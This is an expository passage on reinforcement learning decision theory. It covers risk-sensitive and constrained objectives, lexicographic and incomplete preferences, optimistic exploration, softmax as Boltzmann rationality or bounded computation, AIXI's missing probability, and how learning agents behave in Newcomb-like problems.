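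For the coin, the designer can aim for a total of 1 by starting the stock at −1 and using f(x) = −x². If the coin gives 0, the stock stays at −1, and picking 1 brings it to 0 and gives a reward of 0 − (−1) = 1. If the coin gives 1, the stock rises to 0, and picking 1 brings it to 1 and gives a reward of −1. The agent therefore picks the opposite of the coin without being told to.

The same method handles the one-cup coffee drinker with f(x) = −|x|. The stock starts at −1, so the first cup earns +1 and the second −1. An agent trained over a range of stocks can also fetch three cups if the designer starts the stock at −3. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent this way on the video game Pong and could then make it finish with various scores they specified.

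Some measures of risk are not expected utilities but can be optimised with a search. For conditional value-at-risk, the average return over, say, the worst 5% of cases, Ávila Pires and colleagues solve the stock problem for many starting values and keep the value that works best. A similar search works for the variance, because the variance is the mean squared distance from a fixed target, minimised over all targets. One can find the policy that maximises the expected value of G − λ(G − c)², where G is the total return and c is the target, and repeat this for other values of c.

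With the stock method, the agent has to learn what to do at every stock it might reach, and the guarantees are weaker in tasks that never end. Suppose the designer wants the highest probability of a positive discounted total, and at each step the agent can either wait, which earns nothing, or collect 1 and stop. Waiting one more step never changes the probability, since the total will be positive whenever the agent collects. An agent that plans one step at a time may therefore wait forever and get nothing. The guarantee for endless discounted tasks excludes such cases by requiring, among other things, that f have no jumps and a limited slope. The function −|x| qualifies, but −x² is covered only in tasks of limited length.

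### Hard constraints

Some designers would rather set a limit than a penalty. They can use a constrained MDP, which has one reward function to maximise and others that restrict what policies may do. Szepesvári (2020) suggests in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that the problems people want to solve are often easiest to specify with several objectives.

Bowling and colleagues show that such a goal can break both independence and continuity. In their example, the agent chooses twice between two actions, L and R. The designer maximises the expected base reward, provided that the expected secondary reward is not negative. Gambles that meet this condition are feasible, and she prefers any of them to any that don't. The payoffs here are one set for which the argument works.

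| History | Base reward | Secondary reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 4 | −1 |
| LR | 1 | 1 |
| RL | 2 | 0 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

Let A be an even gamble between RL and RR, with an expected base reward of 1 and an expected secondary reward of 0.5. The designer prefers A to LL because LL is infeasible. Mixing each half and half with RR reverses her preference. The mixture with A has an expected base reward of 0.5, while the mixture with LL has an expected base reward of 2 and an expected secondary reward of 0, which makes it feasible. This violates independence, because her preference between A and LL depends on whether the other branch of the gamble has enough surplus secondary reward to make up for LL's shortfall.

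For continuity, let B be an even gamble between LR and RR, which is feasible and has a base reward of 0.5. She prefers A to B and B to LL, so some mixture of A and LL ought to be exactly as good as B. But adding LL to A raises the base reward from 1 to as much as 2, until the probability of LL passes one third and the mixture becomes infeasible. Every mixture is either better than B or worse. (Bowling and colleagues name RR as the infeasible history in their continuity example, but their independence example needs RR to be feasible. With LL the argument goes through.)

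The agent's best policy in this environment is to play L and then toss a fair coin between L and R, for a base reward of 2.5 and a secondary reward of 0. A fixed penalty can't single out this policy. Suppose the designer adds the two rewards, with a weight w on the secondary one. Below w = 1.5 the agent always plays LL and violates the constraint, and above 1.5 it always plays LR and gets a base reward of only 1. At exactly 1.5 the two are tied, and the agent has no reason to prefer the coin toss. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives another case in which no linear combination of the rewards induces the best policy.

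Their repair is to put the weight into the state and let it change. In the example, each LL has a secondary reward of −1 and raises the weight, while each LR has one of +1 and lowers it. The weight stays near 1.5 and the agent alternates between the two histories, which gives the right averages. They prove that their method samples actions from the optimal policy, but half the runs in the example still violate the limit. Such violations may be acceptable for energy use over a month, but they make the method a poor way to express a rule like "never hit a pedestrian".

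A designer who wants every run to respect the limit can add the remaining allowance to the state and make the reward minus infinity once the agent overspends it. In the example, this rules out LL and makes RL the best policy, which lowers her base reward by half a point. An infinite penalty also makes learning harder to analyze mathematically. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) tracks a similar running quantity but uses a bounded penalty, so that it can prove limits on both the reward lost and the amount of violation. The designer then has a guarantee that violations stay small, but not that they never occur.

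### Objectives in order of priority

A designer with several objectives, such as punctuality and energy use, can still combine them into a single reward by weighting and adding them, provided she accepts some exchange rate between them. If she refuses any exchange rate, she can't combine them this way. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out which multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks a single Markov reward can express, and found that it can't express most of them.

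A designer who puts safety strictly first violates continuity but can still satisfy independence. The mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence still have a utility, though it may be a list of numbers instead of a single number. These lists are compared lexicographically, like words in a dictionary, so only the first entry that differs matters.

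Shakerinava and colleagues extended this result to sequences of events. They add the version of memorylessness that allows for events that end the task. Their main theorem states that preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a lexicographic utility u, with d entries for some d, such that the empty sequence has utility 0 and

u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ)

for every event e and every sequence τ that follows it. The reward r(e) is now a list of d numbers. The discount Γ(e) is a d × d matrix with positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros above it, or all zeros if nothing after e matters. The zeros above the diagonal prevent a lower priority from ever affecting a higher one. If d = 1, the formula is the familiar one, with a multiplier that may exceed 1.

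Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many entries the list needs, so Shakerinava and colleagues also treat a simple case that needs exactly two. Under their Safety First axiom, one outcome is so bad that any gamble with a chance of it is worse than every safe gamble. The bad outcome has utility (−1, 0), and a safe outcome has utility (0, x), where x is its ordinary utility. Suppose a fast delivery is worth 10 but has a 10% chance of injuring someone, and a slow one is worth 1 and is safe. The fast delivery has utility (−0.1, 9) and the slow one has utility (0, 1), so the slow one is better because its first entry is higher. If the slow delivery were just as dangerous, its utility would be (−0.1, 0.9), and the fast one would be better because the first entries would be equal and its second entry is higher.

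An agent with such rewards always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, provided the diagonal entries of every Γ(e) are below 1. Constrained MDPs don't guarantee such a policy. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to independence, which lexicographic goals satisfy but constrained goals violate.

The drawback is that the second objective counts only when options tie on the first. If a delivery robot can lower the chance of an injury by one in a billion by staying parked, it will stay parked, however many parcels are waiting. Few designers want that, and a taxi company that sends out any cars has already accepted some risk in exchange for fares. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives that can't be traded off may be uncommon in practice.

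They also point out that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. Suppose that any two available policies either have the same chance of injury or differ by at least 0.001, and that all delivery returns lie between 0 and 10. Then any injury penalty above 10,000 ranks the policies in the same order as the lexicographic rule. In a new environment where the differences in risk are smaller, the same penalty could allow a higher risk of injury in exchange for better delivery returns, which the designer had meant to forbid.

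### Outcomes the designer can't rank

A designer who can't rank a quick delivery that dents the parcel against a slow, careful one violates the completeness axiom. If she were merely indifferent, making the slow delivery one minute faster would lead her to prefer it, so if she still can't choose, she had no ranking of the two. In 1962, Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without the completeness axiom.

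One reply is that her goal is incomplete. The robot will have to choose between denting the parcel and being late, and whatever it does will treat one as at least as good as the other. She can either settle this herself or leave it to whoever trains the robot. Abel and colleagues allow goals of this kind, in which the designer ranks some policies and leaves other pairs open. Any reward that agrees with the rankings she gave then counts as correct. But the reward will also rank the pairs she left open, because it sets a rate at which minutes of delay compensate for dents, even though nobody chose that rate.

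The other reply is that the completeness axiom is too strong. Aumann held that a rational person may decline to choose, and von Neumann and Morgenstern also had doubts about completeness. If the designer keeps the other axioms, she can use a list of utilities, one for each objective, and prefer an option only when it is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. Unlike a lexicographic ranking, this method gives no objective priority over another.

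*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi et al., 2026) applies this idea to agents that learn rewards from human comparisons. Such systems commonly discard a pair of options if the person won't choose between them. Drago and colleagues instead let the person answer that the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable, and treat "incomparable" as evidence that objectives conflict.

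Their model gives each answer a score and makes its probability proportional to exp(score). The score for "first better" is half the sum of δ, the list of utility differences between the two options, and the score for "second better" is minus that amount. "Equal" has a constant score α. The score for "incomparable" is a constant β plus κ√d times the standard deviation of δ, where κ is the person's sensitivity to conflict and d is the number of objectives. With α = 0.5, β = 0 and κ = 1, if the quick delivery is 2 units better on speed and 2 units worse on damage, the probability of "incomparable" is about 82%. If it is 2 units better on both, the probability of "first better" is about 73%.

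This way of learning has its own drawbacks. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in the extreme cases has a convex loss, so a program that fits the model step by step may end up with a poor fit. The designer must also specify the number of objectives. The result is usually a set of policies, none of which beats another on every objective, rather than a single best policy.

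A robot can follow only one policy at a time, so somebody still has to choose from that set. But this choice is easier than the one the designer couldn't make at the start, when she had to rank a dented parcel against a late one in the abstract. Now she can compare a few complete policies by how many dents and late parcels each would produce in a year.

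## Choosing how the agent turns values into actions

Once the designer has specified a reward, the agent still needs a rule for choosing actions. A learning agent has only estimates of its actions' Q-values, can improve those estimates only by trying actions, and needs time to compare its options. These limits complicate the obvious rule of always taking the action with the highest Q-value.

### Deriving beliefs from rewards

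Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given and derived utilities. A designer who has written a reward has already supplied the utilities, so Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, went the other way and derived the agent's probabilities from its choices. They offer the agent contracts. A contract lists a reward for each possible outcome of some event, and an agent that rejects it gets 0. Suppose a robot is about to find a door open or locked. The contract (3, −1) pays 3 if the door is open and costs 1 if it is locked. A rational agent, in their sense, meets four conditions:

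- It finds every contract acceptable, rejectable or both.
- It finds a contract acceptable exactly when it finds the reverse contract, with gains and losses swapped, rejectable.
- If it accepts two contracts, it also accepts their sum and any positive multiple of either.
- It accepts any contract that can't lose and never accepts one that is certain to lose.

These conditions imply that the agent has a probability for each outcome, accepts every contract whose expected reward is positive and rejects every contract whose expected reward is negative. On a graph of all contracts about the door, the acceptable ones lie on one side of a straight line through (0, 0), and the slope of the line gives the probabilities. If the robot finds (3, −1) both acceptable and rejectable, its probability p for an open door satisfies 3p = 1 − p, so p is 25%. It must then accept (4, −1) and reject (2, −1). The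 robot can behave this way without calculating with probabilities. Sunehag and Hutter point out that the decision-maker could be a dog or just a set of rules.

Treating the choice of a whole policy as one decision extends the result to a sequence of actions. Each policy can lead to different histories with different total rewards, and the agent picks the policy with the highest expected total. If the agent's beliefs are a weighted mixture of many possible environments, it is a version of AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

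### When optimism pays

AIXI explores as much as its beliefs justify if it can plan for its whole life. Real agents plan over a much shorter period than their designers care about. Sunehag and Hutter (2015) argue in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* that such an agent should sometimes be more optimistic than expected-utility maximisation allows.

One of their examples is a line of six positions. The agent starts at the left end, where it earns 0 per step. The four middle positions earn −1, and the right end earns either +1 or −1, but the agent doesn't know which. Suppose it considers both equally likely and plans with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Walking to the right end is worth about 3.1 if the reward there is +1, and about −6.1 if it is −1 and the agent has to walk back. The average is −1.5, so the agent stays at the left end forever and never learns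 what the right end earns. If the designer's own discount factor is 0.99, the same trip is worth about 42 to her on average, so the agent's choice is correct for its own discount factor but too short-sighted for her purposes.

To remedy this, Sunehag and Hutter weaken the second condition. An agent that rejects a contract must still accept the reverse, but it may now accept both. A bookmaker could exploit somebody who accepted both sides of many bets at once. Sunehag and Hutter reply that the agent makes its decisions one at a time and may have to accept a contract to learn the outcome. Under the weaker conditions, the agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one, and it accepts a contract if any of them gives a positive expected reward. On the line, it acts as though the right end earns +1, so it goes there and finds out.

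Optimism differs from exploring whatever is most uncertain. An optimistic agent would never try an option that returns between 0 and 0.3 when another is sure to return at least 0.7. But it would choose an option that returns between 0.2 and 0.85 over one that returns between 0.7 and 0.8, even if their averages were 0.525 and 0.75, because the first might turn out better.

Suppose the true environment is one of a finite list of deterministic environments. The optimist picks the one where the highest return is possible, follows the best policy for it until an observation contradicts it, and then picks again. Sunehag and Hutter prove that the optimist eventually acts optimally. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, they also bound the number of steps at which it falls more than ε short of the best value still available. With ten environments, a discount factor γ of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound is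 about 414 steps.

The bound grows with the number of environments on the list, which can be enormous. Ten unknown yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible environments but only 20 "laws", each stating one value of one fact. An observation that contradicts a law eliminates every environment containing that law, and the bound then grows with the number of laws instead of the number of environments.

The guarantee covers only what is still achievable after the agent's past actions, so an agent that destroys itself makes no further errors. In one of Hutter's examples, one action leads to the lowest reward forever and another to the highest, and nothing indicates which is which. Sunehag and Hutter suggest that a cautious agent first rule out every action that leads to disaster in some possible environment, then choose optimistically among the rest, but in Hutter's example this rules out both actions.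 Optimism therefore suits a simulator, or a task in which the agent can always recover, much better than a street with pedestrians.

### The softmax rule

An agent can also keep exploring by randomising its choices. The softmax rule gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × its Q-value), where β is a positive number that controls how strongly the agent favours actions with higher Q-values. An agent that follows this rule is called Boltzmann-rational. Researchers also use the rule to model human error.

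For Q-values of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the weights are e² = 7.39, e = 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The mean value of the chosen action is 1.58. Many algorithms that use softmax also add a bonus for randomness, equal to 1/β times the entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a). The entropy here is 0.83, which brings the total to 2.41. This total, the soft value, equals

V = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(a)).

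The bonus conflicts with the independence axiom, under which a gamble is worth the weighted average of its prizes, here 1.58. The soft value is higher than that, and even higher than the value of the best action. Without the bonus, giving the agent another option can lower its value. Softmax has a mean value of 1.73 with only the first two actions, but adding the third lowers it to 1.58, even though the agent doesn't have to take it.

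### Separating chance from choice

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, resolves the conflict by applying independence only to chance, the randomness in the environment. An agent that faces a lottery has to take what comes. An agent that chooses at random could still have chosen otherwise, and Pitis argues that this freedom can make the choice worth more than a lottery with the same odds. The axioms are:

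1. Preferences over plans without deliberate randomness satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. These preferences are dynamically consistent, as in Pitis's earlier work on discounting.
3. Irrelevant alternatives don't matter, in two senses. The ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their Q-values. And an action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed.
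4. A better action has a higher probability, and raising an action's Q-value never lowers the value of having the choice.

The theorem covers finite MDPs with at least three actions and discounts bounded below 1. It also assumes that the recursion for Q-values still holds when the agent will choose at random in the next state. The agent then satisfies the axioms if and only if, for some β > 0, it follows the softmax rule, values each state by the soft value V, and computes its Q-values as

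Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a) × expected V(s′).

The exponential comes from comparing three actions. By the first part of axiom 3, there is a function ψ such that π(a)/π(b) = ψ(Q(a) − Q(b)). The ratios have to agree with one another:

π(a)/π(b) × π(b)/π(c) = π(a)/π(c).

So ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂) for any two differences d₁ and d₂. By axiom 4, ψ is increasing, and the only increasing functions that turn sums into products are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd). In the example, an action that is better by 1 is 2.72 times as likely, and one that is better by 2 is 2.72² = 7.39 times as likely. With only two actions, there is just one ratio and no others it must be consistent with, so many other rules would also satisfy the axioms.

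The second part of axiom 3 produces the entropy bonus. Adding an action that the agent will choose with probability p must raise the value by an amount that depends only on p. The total must also be the same whatever order we add the actions in. Pitis shows that the amount must then be −(1/β) log(1 − p). If we start with the action worth 2, adding the action worth 1, which the agent then chooses 27% of the time, raises the value by 0.31. Adding the action worth 0, which the agent then chooses 9% of the time, raises it by another 0.09, to 2.41.

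The axioms exclude some common alternatives. An ε-greedy agent takes the best action except for a fraction ε of the time, when it picks at random. With ε = 0.1 and our three actions, the ones worth 1 and 0 are equally likely. Without the action worth 2, the one worth 1 becomes 19 times as likely as the one worth 0. Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a value for each action from its beliefs and takes the highest, also violates the axioms. In an example of Pitis's, one action is three times as likely as another, but only twice as likely once a third is available. This is weak evidence against Thompson sampling, because the third action in that example is chosen only in cases where the first would otherwise have been. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike cites a proof that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in general environments.

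Always taking the best action violates only axiom 4, which requires a bad action to be more likely than a worse one, because this rule gives both a probability of 0. Pitis therefore describes the choice between the two rules as a design decision about whether the agent should value its own ability to choose.

Pitis takes the value of choice as a premise and concedes that the axioms don't explain it. If the three Q-values are certain, the freedom to choose is worth 2, the value of the best action, and it is hard to see where another 0.41 could come from. The bonus makes more sense if the Q-values are estimates. Suppose each true value is the estimate plus independent noise with a Gumbel distribution, and the agent sees the true values just before it acts. If it always takes the best action, it chooses each action with its softmax probability, and its expected value is the soft value, up to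 a constant. Econometricians used such noise to derive the same recursion for sequences of decisions decades before reinforcement learning researchers adopted it. Pitis adds that making this argument exact would require justifying the noise model and showing how the noise carries over from one step to the next.

### Duplicate actions

The main objection to softmax concerns similar actions. If a robot can leave by either of two equally good doors, it uses each half the time. If it then gets a second command for the left door that has exactly the same effect as the first, softmax treats the three commands as separate actions with a probability of 1/3 each. The probability of leaving by the left door rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the doors are still equally good.

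Pitis describes a language model with 11 equally good candidate answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Softmax gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91%. Pitis concludes that softmax suits agents whose actions are independent, and that designers shouldn't use it when many actions are near-duplicates. Designers can test for this by picking two actions and checking whether the ratio of their probabilities ought to change when other actions are added or removed. Where softmax is suitable, they can add or remove actions without recalibrating the rest.

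To handle duplicates, Pitis recommends nested logit, a model from economics in which the agent first chooses a group of similar actions and then an action within it. With a sensitivity of 10 within groups and 1 between them, the ten paraphrases have a combined probability of 56%. But somebody has to decide which actions belong together, which may be difficult when a robot has thousands of possible movements.

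Duplicates also distort the soft value. With β = 1, a room where the robot has three actions, each worth 0, has a soft value of log 3, or about 1.10, while a room with a single action worth 1 has a soft value of 1. An agent that plans with soft values will more often go to the first room, where it earns nothing. The designer can limit this by raising β, which shrinks the bonus for having more actions.

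### Softmax as a limit on computation

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, reach nearly the same formula without assuming that choice is valuable. Their agent starts with default probabilities p₀, which it would follow if it didn't think at all. Moving away from them takes effort. They assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on the probability of what remains, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that less probable results cost more. The cost of reaching something with probability p must then be −(1/β) log p. The agent maximises

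Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log(p(a)/p₀(a)),

which is its expected utility minus the cost of departing from the default. The solution is p(a) proportional to p₀(a) × exp(βU(a)). With a uniform default and utilities of 2, 1 and 0, this gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 again.

The value of the decision, however, is 1.31, which is the mean of 1.58 minus a penalty of 0.27 for departing from the default. This lies between 1, the value of choosing at random, and 2, the value of the best action.

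| Actions available (β = 1) | Pitis's soft value | Ortega and Braun's value, uniform default |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 2.31 | 1.62 |
| 2, 1 and 0 | 2.41 | 1.31 |
| 0, 0 and 0 | 1.10 | 0 |

Adding a useless action slightly raises the value in Pitis's theory, because the agent has one more option, but lowers it in Ortega and Braun's, because the agent has more to search through. Ortega and Braun's agent also has no reason to visit the room with three useless actions.

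Ortega and Braun interpret β as the amount of searching the agent does. For example, an agent might draw at random from three options with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, keeping the best so far. Its expected utility is 1 after one draw, 1.44 after two, 1.67 after three, 1.79 after four and 1.86 after five. If each draw reduces utility by 0.1, the agent does best to stop after four. This kind of search only approximates softmax. The best of three draws has a utility of 2, 1 or 0 with probabilities of 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04, and no β gives exactly these probabilities. Ortega and Braun prove only that the difference vanishes quickly as the number of draws grows.

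This picture helps to solve an old puzzle about bounded rationality. If an agent had to calculate the best use of its limited resources, it would face a harder problem than the original one. Ortega and Braun's agent skips this calculation and searches until its resources run out. Only an observer describes the result as a trade-off between utility and the resources used.

For a designer, the default probabilities are the most important difference. She can use them to deal with duplicates by giving the two commands for the left door a default probability of 1/4 each and the right door 1/2. Ortega and Braun reply similarly to critics of softmax that a new option may change both the default and β. But a bad default is hard to overcome. If the actions worth 2, 1 and 0 have default probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%, an agent with β = 1 still takes the worst action 64% of the time. At β = 3 this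 falls to 4%.

Current language models learn with a version of this formula. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes methods that sample several answers to a prompt, raise the probability of those with higher reward, and penalize moving away from a reference policy. The penalty is Ortega and Braun's cost, with the reference policy as the default.

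On their reading, the designer should raise β when computation requires fewer resources, and she has no reason to want the remaining randomness. On Pitis's reading, β is part of what the agent is trying to achieve, so changing it changes the objective. Neither theory determines the value of β. Multiplying every reward by 10 expresses the same preferences, but it makes a softmax agent with a fixed β behave much more predictably, because it has the same effect on the policy as multiplying β by 10.

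Pitis proves that if every discount is at most some constant less than 1, the agent's expected return, not counting the bonus, never falls as β rises. If some actions have discounts above 1, there may be no finite soft value when β is low. In Pitis's example, a safe action earns 10 with a discount of 0.5, and a risky one earns −25 with a discount of 2. The best policy is to take the safe action every time, which is worth 20. A softmax agent sometimes takes the risky action, which doubles the weight of everything afterwards, and for β below about 0.38 there is no finite soft value. An extra axiom excludes such cases by requiring that the distant future eventually stop mattering, whatever the agent does.

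### Histories the model leaves open

So far, the agent's model has given every possible future a probability, but AIXI's model, in its most general form, doesn't. AIXI mixes the predictions of a vast range of programs, giving simpler ones more weight. Some of these programs produce a few observations and then run forever without producing another, and no algorithm can filter them all out. The probabilities of AIXI's next observation may therefore add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, for example, it isn't obvious what the agent should assume about the missing 0.1.

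Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) argue that the missing probability is naturally interpreted as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Under this interpretation, the agent counts only the rewards it receives before it dies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) compares two definitions of value and notes that the difference between them matters only when some probability is missing.

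Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the missing probability could equally represent ignorance. On this reading, the model has stopped making predictions, but the world may continue. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent that values each policy under the distribution that is worst for it, whereas Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent uses the best.

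They describe an environment with two actions. Action 1 earns 1. Action 2 earns 2, but half the time the model breaks off before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a weight of 2⁻ᵗ, and 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards. Which policy is better depends on what happens after the break:

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
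| Ignorance, assuming the worst possible rewards | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the second row, the worst case after a break is a reward of 1 at every step, so action 2 is never worse than action 1. If 0 were also a possible reward, the worst case would be 0 forever, and the value of action 2 would fall to 2/3, as in the first row. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two treatments always agree when rewards are never negative and 0 is among them. If all rewards are negative, death counts as an escape, and Martin and colleagues found that such agents can become suicidal. An agent that is pessimistic about missing predictions would instead expect the worst possible rewards to continue.

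Wyeth and Hutter also let the designer replace the sum of rewards with other utility functions over histories, including histories that break off. They require these functions to be continuous, so that events in the distant future make only a small difference. Without this requirement, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent earns 1 − 1/t, without discounting, for first pressing a button at step t, it should press the button eventually, but it can always do better by waiting one more step.

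They find some mathematical support for the worst-case rule. If a program can approximate the utility function and the agent's probabilities from below, it can also approximate the worst-case value from below, but the same isn't always true of the value under the death interpretation. They concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with death. They suggest looking for a principled way to rescale the probabilities instead. For now, a designer has to decide what the agent should assume when its model stops making predictions, because the reward function doesn't specify this.

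## Working out which decision theory a learning algorithm follows

So far, the agent's environment has responded only to what the agent does. Other people and programs may also respond to what they expect the agent to do, and then causal and evidential decision theory can recommend different actions. Designers usually choose a learning algorithm rather than program either theory into the agent. Which theory the trained agent follows then depends on which averages the algorithm compares and on what the others are trying to predict.

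In many reinforcement learning problems, EDT and CDT recommend the same actions, so it makes no difference which one the algorithm follows. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment on *Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning* (IAFF-User-111, 2015) that the two theories differ only if the environment is correlated with the agent's choice of policy other than through the effects of its actions. An MDP treats any link between action and outcome as an effect of the action, so the two theories always agree within an MDP.

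### Repeating what has worked

One of the simplest learning rules, which psychologists call the law of effect, is to do whatever has been followed by high reward in similar situations. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, argues that an agent that follows this rule through a series of Newcomb-like problems ends up following EDT. The agent keeps the average reward that has followed each action and needs no beliefs about causes. Over many rounds these averages approach E[R | action], the expected reward given that the agent took the action, which is what EDT maximises.

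If an agent faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, with a predictor that guesses each choice correctly 90% of the time, its average payoffs approach the expected values that evidential decision theory assigns, which are $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. The agent therefore learns to take one box. Oesterheld calls this result trivial to prove but says it often surprises people.

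An earlier experiment seems to fit. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) ran unmodified learning algorithms on Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, and reported that the algorithms reach the solution with maximum expected utility. In the traditional contrast between expected utility and dominance, that solution to Newcomb's problem is to take only one box.

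An agent that learns from its own past can also avoid a mistake that critics attribute to EDT. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Petting a kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause infection, but it is evidence of infection, so EDT recommends against it. Suppose petting is worth 1, having the parasite is worth −10, and 60% of people who pet kittens have the parasite, compared with 20% of those who don't. An agent that learns from other people's records finds an average of −5 after petting and −2 after not petting, so it learns not to pet the kitten. An agent that learns by repeatedly trying both actions itself is either infected every time or healthy every time. If it is infected, it gets −9 for petting and −10 for not petting. If it is healthy, it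 gets 1 and 0. Either way, it learns to pet the kitten. What an agent learns to do therefore depends on the designer's choice of data as well as on the learning rule.

### Environments that respond to the policy

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied agents whose environment responds to the policy itself. In one of their examples, a company tests careful driving by having a self-driving car choose a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning. Other drivers don't know which style it chose, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving probably turns out to be worth the extra travel time. If the company then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn that they can cut in front. Journeys will take longer than in the test, and some of the safety benefit will disappear.

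Bell and colleagues model such cases with a Newcomblike decision process. It has the same parts as an MDP, but the next state and the reward can depend on the agent's whole policy as well as on the current state and action. The environment can respond in any way, whereas the other players in a game give their best response. The model therefore suits drivers who have only a rough idea of how a car behaves and don't reason carefully about rare crashes.

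In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. Let p be the probability with which the agent's policy takes one box. The predictor knows p and fills the opaque box with that same probability, so taking one box earns 10p on average and taking both earns 10p + 5. The policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

| Probability of one-boxing | Average after taking one box | Average after taking both | Average for the policy |
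|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

In every row, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. But a policy earns more if it takes one box more often, so the best policy always takes one box.

### Ratifiable policies

A policy is ratifiable if every action it chooses is best, given that the agent is following this policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, only the policy with p = 0 is ratifiable, because taking both boxes is better at every p. The best policy, p = 1, is not ratifiable because an agent that follows it would gain 5 by taking both boxes once.

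In their main theorem, Bell and colleagues prove that if an agent chooses by Q-values and its policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy, at least in the states that the agent keeps visiting. The theorem requires the agent to become greedy, so that the probability of choosing an action with a clearly lower Q-value than the best one goes to zero. It also requires that, if the policy converges, the Q-values approach the true expected returns under that policy. If the final policy kept choosing an action that was worse than another, the Q-values would eventually reflect the difference and the agent would stop choosing it.

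Q-learning meets the second condition if the agent tries every action infinitely often, reduces its step size at a suitable rate, and acts in an environment that responds smoothly to small changes in the policy. Under the same smoothness assumption, Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists. In Newcomb's problem, the theorem means a well-designed Q-learner can only end up taking both boxes, for an average of 5 instead of 10.

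An agent that stops exploring can do better by accident. The theorem then guarantees only that all the actions the agent still takes are equally good, which is true of any policy that always takes the same action. Suppose an agent valued taking both boxes at 5 early on, when it usually did so, and now takes one box nearly every time and values that at 10. Each time it tries both boxes, it gets about 15. With a step size of 0.1, seven such tries raise its estimate for both boxes from 5 to about 10.2, and it switches to taking both. If it stops exploring before the seventh try, it keeps taking one box and getting 10.

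Ratifiable policies can also be poor when the agent has nothing to gain by deviating from the best policy. Suppose an agent must pick the same option as a copy of itself, and each gets a reward of 2 if both pick a, 1 if both pick b, and 0 otherwise. If the agent picks a with probability x, the expected reward is 2x for option a and 1 − x for option b. Always picking a and always picking b are both ratifiable, though always picking b yields half as much reward. An agent that starts out picking a less than a third of the time gets more reward on average from b and tends to get stuck picking it.

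Philosophers disagree about whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable. A designer who has seen an agent get 5 when it could have got 10 may not care about that debate, but she will want to know why Oesterheld's agent did better.

### What the predictor knows

The two agents may well run the same algorithm. The difference is in the predictor. If it guesses each action with 90% accuracy, the million is there nine times out of ten when the agent takes one box, however often the agent does so. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary MDP can represent this version. Always taking one box is then ratifiable, and Q-learning finds this policy.

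A predictor that knows only the policy can't predict the agent's random choice on a given round. If p is 0.5, the opaque box is full half the time whether the agent takes one box or both. The agent's average rewards still estimate E[R | action], but its policy is nearly constant while it collects them, so the action provides no further evidence about the box. An evidential theorist who knew her own p exactly would also take both boxes.

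Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because a program can act at least pseudo-randomly, while anyone with its source code can know the probabilities. But a predictor that also had the seed of the program's random number generator could foresee every exploratory action, and the agent would then learn to take one box. A designer who wants to know what her agent will learn therefore needs to ask whether others can predict its individual actions or only its general habits. For example, other drivers know that a certain type of car tends to brake early, but not when its software is about to try something different.

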